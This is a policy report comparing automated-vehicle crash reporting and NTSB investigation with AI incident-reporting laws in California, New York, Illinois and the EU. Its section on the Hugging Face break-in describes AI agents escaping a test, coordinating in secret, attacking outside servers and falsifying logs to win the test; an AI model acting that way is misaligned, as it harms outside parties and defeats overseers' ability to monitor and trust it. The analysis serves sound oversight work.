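Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid OMB control number. In March 2023, OMB approved the reporting program for three years, so NHTSA had to seek another approval in 2026. It received fourteen comments, mostly in favor, and sent the request to OMB in May. Companies kept filing reports, and the published files cover crashes up to August 2026.

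Consumer Reports supported the extension but wanted a stricter order. It argued that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential, and that a company that can receive data from its cars should be required to find reportable crashes in that data.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' trade group, objected to continuing the order in its current form. It pointed out that Level 2 features were in a little over a quarter of new vehicles when NHTSA issued the order, and that by the 2025 model year roughly half offered a basic version. The group argued that a reporting requirement covering most new cars should go through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft and has to respond to criticism. It also asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 from the order and to shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, as in a United Nations regulation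 on driver assistance.

NHTSA and the Alliance measure the reporting burden differently. NHTSA expects companies to file about 9,600 reports a year, including updates, and estimates that this will take 19,208 hours, or roughly 175 hours per company. The Alliance replied that companies have to examine every crash they hear about to find the few they must report. Under a separate federal program, manufacturers already submit about 18,000 injury, death and property damage claims and notices a year.

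The carmakers' argument about procedure is stronger than their argument for dropping Level 2 reports. NHTSA has partly accepted the procedural argument by planning a rulemaking to turn the order into a regulation. But it credits Level 2 reports with informing numerous investigations, and a supervising driver doesn't guarantee safety when inattention is one of the main hazards. The agency kept the order unchanged for now. Shladover had called for companies to report near misses as well, but NHTSA declined to require this because of the extra work for companies.

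### California's collision and disengagement reports

California began collecting crash reports years before the federal government. Since 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies testing automated vehicles on public roads to report, within ten days, any collision that causes damage, injury or death. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarizes an early study of these reports by Favarò and colleagues, which covered September 2014 to March 2017. In most of the crashes, another vehicle hit the automated one from behind, usually while the automated vehicle was stopped or barely moving.

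The DMV's testing rules also required companies to report their disengagements each year. A disengagement occurs when the automated mode switches off because of a detected failure, or when the test driver has to take over for safety. Companies also reported the miles they had driven, so journalists and investors could rank them by miles per disengagement.

These rankings were a poor guide to safety. A company testing on wide suburban streets will record fewer disengagements than one testing in a crowded city center, even if its software is worse. Companies also had room to decide which takeovers were necessary for safety. A company could even improve its figure by telling test drivers to wait longer before intervening, which makes testing more dangerous. The measure also doesn't apply to driverless services, which have no test driver to take over.

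*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that disengagement and crash reports are useful for monitoring but were not designed for comparing the safety of different systems. The mileage figures have proved more useful than the disengagement counts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared 23.4 million automated miles from the California reports with incidents in a public database. The number of incidents was almost flat over time, while incidents per mile appeared to fall, which illustrates how dividing by miles can change the apparent trend. Neither trend was statistically significant, and some of the incidents came from other states, so the paper does not establish that the vehicles became safer.

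### Crashes without miles

The federal order does not require companies to report miles driven or fleet size, so readers cannot tell from crash counts alone which operator is safer. An operator with 100 crashes in 50 million miles has two crashes per million miles, while one with 20 crashes in 5 million miles has four. In 2026, NHTSA refused a request to add mileage to the order. It described the order as an "early-warning mechanism" for finding defects and said it could ask for mileage in a follow-up investigation. That is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, since a single strange crash may be enough to justify an inquiry. But the public cannot calculate crash rates unless a company volunteers its mileage.

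Jang compared the types of crash rather than their frequency, which made the data usable without mileage. After removing duplicates and irrelevant filings, Jang used a language model to classify the narratives of 2,450 crashes involving automated driving systems. For 2021 to 2024, single-vehicle crashes made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of police-reported crashes with human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into it, while the ratio for human drivers is one to one. The comparison cannot show whether automated vehicles crash more or less often overall.

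The study also found several ways the federal data can mislead. The automated vehicle alone needed a tow in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle needed one in 159, even though the other vehicle usually hit the automated one. Jang attributes this to operators collecting any car that cannot resume driving itself, however slight the damage, which makes a tow a poor sign of severity.

Companies also fill in the form differently. Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting only the "None" entries for 2021 to 2024 therefore returns 455 Waymo crashes and one crash from another company. Company narratives also left out the injury in at least 7.5% of crashes with a recorded injury, and the airbag deployment in 18% of crashes with a deployed airbag.

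### How many miles are enough: the rule of three

Even when mileage is known, the rates of rare events are hard to measure. If a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, its true death rate is probably not zero, since the fleet may just have been lucky. The rule of three gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with that record.

Let *r* be the true rate of deaths per mile, and assume that deaths occur independently and at a constant rate. The number of deaths in *n* miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and the probability of no deaths at all is e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

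e^(−*rn*) = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *rn* = −ln(0.05) ≈ 2.996, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*. A record of no deaths in 10 million miles therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3 deaths per 10 million miles, or 30 per 100 million.

In NHTSA's annual statistics for 2019 to 2024, the US road death rate was between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million vehicle miles. If a fleet drives *n* miles without a death, the upper bound on its death rate is 3/*n*, so it would need between about 215 million and 270 million miles to bring the bound down to the US rate. With one death, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the fleet would need between about 340 million and 430 million miles.

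That would only show that the fleet is probably no worse than human drivers. Showing a modest improvement takes far more driving. A fleet with a true death rate 20% below the human rate would typically need to drive four to five billion miles before the 95% upper bound on its death rate fell below the human rate.

The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant, but operators keep changing their software, so miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. Operators usually pool miles across versions anyway, because few versions would accumulate enough on their own.

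### What the robotaxi figures show

Waymo's robotaxi fleet is the best documented because the company publishes its mileage. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares the fleet's crash rates with Waymo's estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
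|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The Waymo crash data come from the company's reports under the federal order, and the human benchmark comes from police records and state mileage data. Waymo's researchers leave out freeways and give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crash rate with the first figure would make the fleet look twice as dangerous as it is.

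Waymo vehicles had about three serious-injury crashes, compared with about 58 expected from the benchmark. Three is a small count, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The 95% upper bound for three observed crashes is about 7.8, or 0.03 per million miles, which is roughly a seventh of the human rate.

The benchmark for any reported injury depends more on assumptions. Waymo adjusts the figure for human drivers using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 75% instead of 82%.

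Empty cars also complicate injury comparisons, because fewer people are there to be hurt in a crash. Jang found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a vehicle with no passengers. Among the more serious crashes, the lack of passengers explained about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles in how often someone was injured. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty seats do not explain most of the improvement, though they may exaggerate the drop in injuries.

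Waymo's staff wrote much of this research, including the peer-reviewed papers that set out the method. The company publishes the underlying data so others can repeat the calculations. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, worked with Waymo on a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the study found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Claims are a useful check because they don't depend on how a company fills in NHTSA's form.

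The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, offers a more independent estimate. The institute's 2026 analysis found, according to Jang, that driverless Waymo vehicles were involved in 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. The reduction is smaller than in Waymo's headline figures, but it covers a broader class of crashes, including many without injuries.

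Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. The studies don't cover other robotaxi companies and provide little evidence about driving on freeways or in snow.

Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. Its total has reached the range that the rule of three requires, but that rule assumes no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo's vehicles. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The national death rate is also hard to compare with Waymo's, because it includes rural roads and freeways and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved.

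## Incident reporting for general-purpose models

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require developers of general-purpose models to report certain incidents to a public authority. These requirements are much like NHTSA's crash reporting, but the documents behind them refer mainly to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into another company's servers, and California concluded that its new law did not require a report.

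### Where the reporting rules came from

The AI Incident Database, a public archive of news and research reports about AI failures, was an early attempt to keep such a record. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, named two models for it. One was the US database of aviation accidents, which indexes each event by details such as location, weather and phase of flight. The other was Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a list that gives each publicly known software flaw a unique number so that everyone can refer to it in the same way. The AI database also numbers its incidents. Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, brought together 18 reports.

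McGregor's paper uses a car crash as part of the case for having a database, but bases the design on aviation. The paper's opening sentence mentions transportation as a field where AI failures can be dangerous, and cites the NTSB's 2017 report on a collision between a truck and a car under automated control. McGregor saw a limit to the aviation model. Aircraft accidents share a "well-defined operational context", but people can use AI in any context, so the database had to accept kinds of failure that nobody had foreseen.

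*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine US industries for lessons: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It does not include road vehicles. Workplace safety covers factory robots, but the paper's main discussion does not address robots.

Wei and Heim mention NHTSA in that discussion only to warn about vague rules. When it was unclear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some carmakers denied that there were any defects, or that the defects affected safety. One later recalled vehicles for the same problems NHTSA had identified. Wei and Heim also cite Kesari (2023), who found a similar loophole in state laws on data breaches. Some laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken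 the encryption key.

Wei and Heim explain that reporting systems differ because they serve different purposes. Some hold companies accountable, so reporting is mandatory and companies can be fined for failing to report. Others help an industry learn from its mistakes, and these work better when people have little to fear from reporting. The usual example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details from the reports and has received more than two million since 1975. With some exceptions, the FAA cannot use them to punish anyone. A similar program for railroads attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, because these companies compete hard and already withhold much information about their models.

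The idea reached California law after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill, in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for policy advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was the result. Its chapter on reporting uses the term "adverse event reporting", which comes mostly from medicine. The chapter refers to the aviation system, the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, and, repeatedly, the federal cybersecurity agency. It mentions NHTSA only in half a sentence, which notes that the agency receives reports of vehicle safety defects, and in part of a footnote about the agency's reporting portal. Neither mentions the Standing General Order, which by then had required reports of automated vehicle crashes for four years.

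According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53, the narrower bill that followed, "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The law's findings, which AGORA reproduces online in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also credit the working group. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, then copied California's SB 53, defining a reportable incident in almost the same words. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says the Illinois law "largely tracks" the other two. The Daily Herald reported that at the bill signing, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, listed automobiles with electricity and air travel as technologies that governments had made trustworthy through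 safeguards. His comparison does not show that the drafters consulted any vehicle rule. The documented sources of these reporting duties are other AI laws, which in turn drew on reporting in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity.

### What the laws require

The three state laws apply to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the computing threshold in the EU AI Act. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which the laws define as any of four events:

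- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

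A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

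The EU AI Act uses the broader term "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report these incidents. Article 73 requires the same of providers of high-risk AI systems, some of which are built on such models.

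| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Same definition | Same definition | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from concluding, or having reason to believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours from having reason to believe that one has occurred | "Without undue delay" | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure |
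| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | Same | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred |
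| Publicity | Confidential; anonymized annual summary from 2027 | Confidential; anonymized annual summary from 2028 | Confidential; anonymized annual summary by 2029 | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Set by each member state |

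New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and approved the amended text in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm alert). The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's law was therefore the only one of the three in force when the break-in happened.

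The deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so it cannot gain time by delaying a formal conclusion.

The state penalties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, and are small for companies of that size. California's maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold. Smaller frontier developers must also report but face no fine under these provisions if they don't. By comparison, fines under NHTSA's 2021 crash reporting order could reach about $115 million for a related series of violations.

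Who receives the reports also matters. Wei and Heim found that regulators usually run mandatory systems, while agencies without regulatory powers more easily win the trust of the people who report. California's Office of Emergency Services is closer to the second kind of agency, but the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report. In Illinois, every report also goes to the attorney general. California's law shields reports from public records requests but does not keep them out of court. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the report were protected from use in court. AI developers may well be just as cautious and reveal as little as the law allows.

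The FRONTIER Act, a proposed federal law, would use a wider trigger for incident reporting. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It would set uniform national standards for incident reporting, among other duties, to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*).

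The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), adopts California's four events with one major change. It drops the requirement that unauthorized access to weights or loss of control result in death or bodily injury. A developer would therefore have to report the theft of its weights even if no one was hurt, whereas California's law requires a report only if someone is hurt or one of the other events occurs.

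### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-2026 OpenAI was running many agents in an internal cybersecurity test. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news outlet, the agents got out of the test environment, gained unauthorized internet access, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were secretly communicating, and about 700 joined the attack. They also falsified parts of their activity logs. They seem to have been trying to gain an advantage in the test.

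The public learned the details from OpenAI and from an outside inquiry that the company had agreed to. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

Three of the four events in the definition clearly do not cover this incident. The rule on model weights requires death or bodily injury. No injuries were reported, so the rule would not have applied even if the agents had reached a frontier model's weights on Hugging Face's servers.

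The rule on catastrophic risk comes closer to applying. The law's list of dangerous conduct includes an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, and the agents had apparently done both. But the harm must also result from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, which on the natural reading means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count toward that sum.

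Most people would describe the event as a loss of control. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the event doesn't qualify under this category either.

The rule on deception more plausibly applies. The agents hid what they were doing and falsified logs, which looks like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. The law makes an exception only for "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were being tested on hacking skills, and that test was not obviously designed to make them deceive OpenAI, so the exception may not apply.

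The remaining requirement is that the deception happen "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The law does not specify a baseline for the increase or a way to measure it. OpenAI could argue that the agents were only pursuing a good test result and did limited damage. A critic could answer that hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on an outside company while concealing their activity, which is how a far more harmful attack might begin. Snow's conclusion is therefore well founded on injury and damage but open to challenge on deception. The developer also makes this judgment first, so the state may never hear of an incident that the developer decides is not reportable.

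### The same facts under other rules

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would probably have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Under the bill, loss of control is reportable even without an injury, and the ordinary meaning of the phrase covers agents that leave their test environment and attack a stranger's servers. But the bill does not define the phrase, so a developer might claim that it never lost control because it could have shut the agents down at any time. The rule on deception would raise the same question as in California, since the bill also requires materially increased catastrophic risk.

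The EU's definition also depends on harm, but it sets the bar lower than California's catastrophic risk rule. One death or serious harm to property is enough. Lawyers could argue about whether a server break-in qualifies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific and sets a five-day deadline for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. It is less clear how far these duties apply when a developer is still testing a model it has not yet put on the European market.

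NHTSA's crash reporting order, by contrast, requires a report when a harmful impact occurs while the driving system is on or shortly after it turns off, so nobody has to estimate whether the crash makes a worse one more likely. A comparable rule for AI agents might require a report whenever an agent enters an outside computer system without permission. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in whatever it thought about catastrophic risk.

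Such a rule would be harder to apply than one based on collisions, because an agent's instructions may be vague about which systems it has permission to use. A developer might also have to report many trivial events, such as an agent opening a file it should have left alone. NHTSA had a similar problem with minor collisions, but it had four years of reports to draw on when it set a damage threshold for reporting some of these collisions.

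### Whether California's trigger is too narrow

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the law's scope, telling Mission Local that it was never meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. This is a fair point about ordinary security breaches, in which criminals attack a company that happens to develop AI, but it is less persuasive here because the developer's own agents carried out the attack.

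OpenAI's leaders, who opposed SB 1047, have since called for SB 53 to be stronger. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If companies file no reports, outsiders cannot easily tell whether nothing reportable has happened or companies are staying silent.

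The narrow trigger follows the advice California received. Bommasani and colleagues recommended starting with "a tightly defined set of harms" and revising the criteria as reports came in, because systems in other fields had collected so many reports that the important ones were hard to find. NHTSA did the opposite with its crash order, starting with a broad trigger and narrowing it later. When serious events are rare, a narrow trigger may produce no reports, leaving the agency without the evidence it needs to learn that the threshold is wrong. The gap came to light only because OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

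California has also made its reporting trigger hard to revise. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, but gives it no power to redefine a critical safety incident. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the annual review it requires from the state's Department of Technology covers only the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Bommasani and colleagues had suggested that lawmakers consider letting agencies expand the criteria. New York and Illinois went a little further than California by having their agencies recommend changes to the law in each annual report. NHTSA, by contrast, has amended its crash-reporting order three times without new legislation.

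### What crash reporting can offer

Prompt incident reports are as useful for AI as for cars. Mission Local reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. SB 53 did not cover that incident either. A prompt report in May could have led officials to ask how OpenAI was containing its agents before the larger break-in.

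A short deadline is easier to meet if the first report can be incomplete. Wei and Heim suggest phased reporting for severe AI incidents, with an initial notice soon after discovery and details later, as in NHTSA's original crash order. The three state AI laws allow but do not require developers to amend their reports, so an agency could learn only what a developer knew in the first few days.

A common reporting form would help agencies recognize the same failure at different companies. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed incidents in which their AI systems gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems. If developers described such events in the same terms, a regulator could compare how the agents got out, how long they went unnoticed and who noticed them.

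The state laws specify only part of such a form. A report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short, plain description. The states' reporting systems must also record whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The laws do not expressly require the model's name or version, or the number of people affected. Companies fill in some fields of NHTSA's much more detailed form in different ways, so free-text reports from AI developers will probably be even harder to compare.

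Reporting forms also need to match across governments. Wei and Heim point to US cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. From 2027, a developer may have to report the same incident to California, New York, Illinois and the EU on different schedules. All three states can accept an equivalent federal reporting system instead, though New York would still want copies of the reports.

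### Where the comparison with crashes fails

A car crash leaves wreckage and often witnesses, and the police, an insurer or a journalist may hear of it before the manufacturer does. NHTSA's order makes use of this by starting a company's reporting deadline when the company receives notice from any source. An AI incident may leave only records on the developer's own computers, and the agents in the OpenAI test had tampered with some of those records. OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May, well before the break-in became public, so even under a broader law there could be a dispute about when the deadline began. A duty to report AI incidents would achieve little unless developers also had to monitor their models, including by keeping records that the models cannot alter.

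Outsiders can calculate crash rates for robotaxi companies that publish their mileage, but general-purpose models have no standard equivalent of mileage. A developer could count an AI agent's conversations, tasks or hours of operation, and each would give a different incident rate. An agent that works alone for a day has far more opportunity to cause trouble than a chatbot that answers one question. The state laws do not require developers to report any of these figures. If California's annual summary shows more incidents each year, readers will not be able to tell whether models are becoming less safe or people are using them more.

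Confidentiality makes the summary even less useful. NHTSA publishes individual crash reports that name the company, while California's summary must combine and anonymize incidents. There are only a few frontier developers, so if only one incident occurs in a year, the agency may have to leave out almost everything of interest to avoid identifying the company. The law's stated reason for secrecy is that the details could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That reason is stronger for a security weakness that others could exploit than for most car crashes, but it does not explain why the company's name should stay secret after the danger has passed.

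Crash reporting is also designed for harm that happens at one place and time. Suppose a model gives subtly wrong advice about mixing two medicines, and over six months 60 users in different cities become seriously ill. No single conversation would look like a disaster, and the developer might never hear of most cases. These illnesses would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because they did not arise from a single incident and the model did not help with a weapon, commit a crime or escape control.

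Medicine and pesticides offer better models for harm of this kind. Wei and Heim describe how US pesticide reporting draws on farm workers, doctors, poison control centers, laboratories and state governments, because none of them sees the whole pattern. A similar system for AI would need reports from users and from the companies that build products on a model. Many of those reports would have to reach the government through businesses. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a public authority.

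Bommasani and colleagues recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. The state laws let members of the public report only critical safety incidents, which an ordinary user is unlikely to recognize. The agencies must review developers' reports but "may" review those from the public.

The AI laws reach further than the vehicle rule only in covering events inside a laboratory. NHTSA's order covers crashes on public roads, so a company need not report a test car that hits a barrier on a private track. This limit is sensible because a track keeps the danger away from the public. An AI laboratory does not contain the danger in the same way if its agents can reach the internet. The state laws therefore cover internal use, and they require large developers to send regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from it, normally every three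 months. The location of OpenAI's test thus did not put the break-in outside SB 53. Under the rule on loss of control, the same events would have been reportable if they had injured anyone.

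## Independent accident investigation

Regulators learn from incident reports that something went wrong, usually in the words of the company responsible, but they need an investigation to find out why. In the United States, the NTSB investigates serious transport accidents. Its inquiry into the death of Elaine Herzberg shows how much an outside investigator can learn about the inner workings of a company that is testing automated software. A federal board modeled on the NTSB investigated cyberattacks but lasted only about three years. The main outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in followed terms that OpenAI had agreed to.

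### How an NTSB inquiry runs

The NTSB dates from 1967, and a 1974 law made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation. It must investigate civil aviation accidents but can choose which road crashes to investigate. It usually picks crashes that raise a safety question beyond the particular driver or location.

The board begins an inquiry with a launch, sending specialists to the scene. On March 19, 2018, it learned of the crash that had killed Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, the day before. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists investigators for the road, the vehicle, the company's operations, human performance and onboard recorders.

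The board then names as parties organizations whose products or operations were involved in the accident and whose engineers can explain them. In the Tempe inquiry, the parties were Uber's self-driving division, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation. Parties supply data and technical help and may propose findings, but the board's own staff write the analysis. NTSB rules bar lawyers and insurers from serving as parties.

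This arrangement is risky because it lets companies help investigate themselves. The board can limit the risk by expelling a party, as it did with Tesla in April 2018 after the company published its own account of a different fatal crash during the investigation. The board can also subpoena documents and witnesses and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, so it can still seek evidence from a company that stops cooperating.

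Investigators publish facts before the board decides on a cause. In May 2018 they released a preliminary report on the Tempe crash, from which KQED reported that the car had detected Herzberg about six seconds before hitting her and that its built-in emergency braking was disabled. In November 2019, two weeks before the meeting to determine the cause, the board released more than 400 pages of reports and documents that did not assign one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). Outsiders could therefore check the facts separately from the board's interpretation.

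At that meeting, the board members voted on the probable cause and on recommendations. The recommendations are not binding, but the Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those addressed to the department.

The board does not assign fault. Federal law also bars the use of the board's accident reports in civil suits for damages over the same accident. Lawyers may still use the investigators' factual reports, but must prove the cause themselves.

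### What the car detected in Tempe

Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at 9:58 p.m., away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo XC90 hit her at 39 mph. Uber had fitted the car with an automated driving system still in development, and an employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The table is based on data the NTSB took from the system.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
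|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and other | Switched between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around |
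| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; began a one-second delay before any braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | No new classification | The operator took the wheel |

The software used an object's type and past positions to predict where it would go. Each time it reclassified an object, it discarded the past positions. Herzberg was crossing the road for more than five seconds, but the software repeatedly treated her as something that had just appeared. It assumed that unknown objects stood still and that a bicycle or vehicle in a lane would travel along it. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

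Uber had also restricted the system's braking. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The system then braked hard only if it could avoid the collision without exceeding 7 meters per second squared of deceleration or a cap on how fast braking could build up. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

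The report's figures are enough to estimate the effect of this rule. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was traveling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s), about 22 meters from the point of impact. Stopping distance is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is speed and *a* is deceleration. At the software's limit of 7 m/s², the car needed about 27 meters to stop, so the system could not avoid the collision. The police calculated that the car could have decelerated at an average of about 9 m/s² on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 meters. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so hard braking would probably not have prevented the impact, but the car would have hit Herzberg at a much lower speed.

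The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but these outcomes are still very different from the actual impact at 39 mph.

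### The operator, the company and the state

The operator told investigators that just before the crash she had been attending to a tablet that displayed the route and let her log unusual events. The tablet's data showed she had not touched it for 19 minutes. A streaming company's records showed her account playing a television show throughout the trip. The car's inward-facing camera recorded her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. Prosecutors later charged the operator.

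The investigators also asked why nobody at Uber had noticed. Supervisors could have used the camera to see what operators were doing, but the company rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules, fired nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos. She had completed the same route 73 times. People tend to stop watching automation after they have seen it work for a long time, which safety researchers call automation complacency.

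Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried a second employee, who logged unusual events. Uber removed this person after installing a tablet that made logging simpler and let the company run more cars. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, without a background in safety management.

Arizona had allowed companies to test automated cars without filing an application or describing how they would manage the risks, as long as a person was in the driver's seat.

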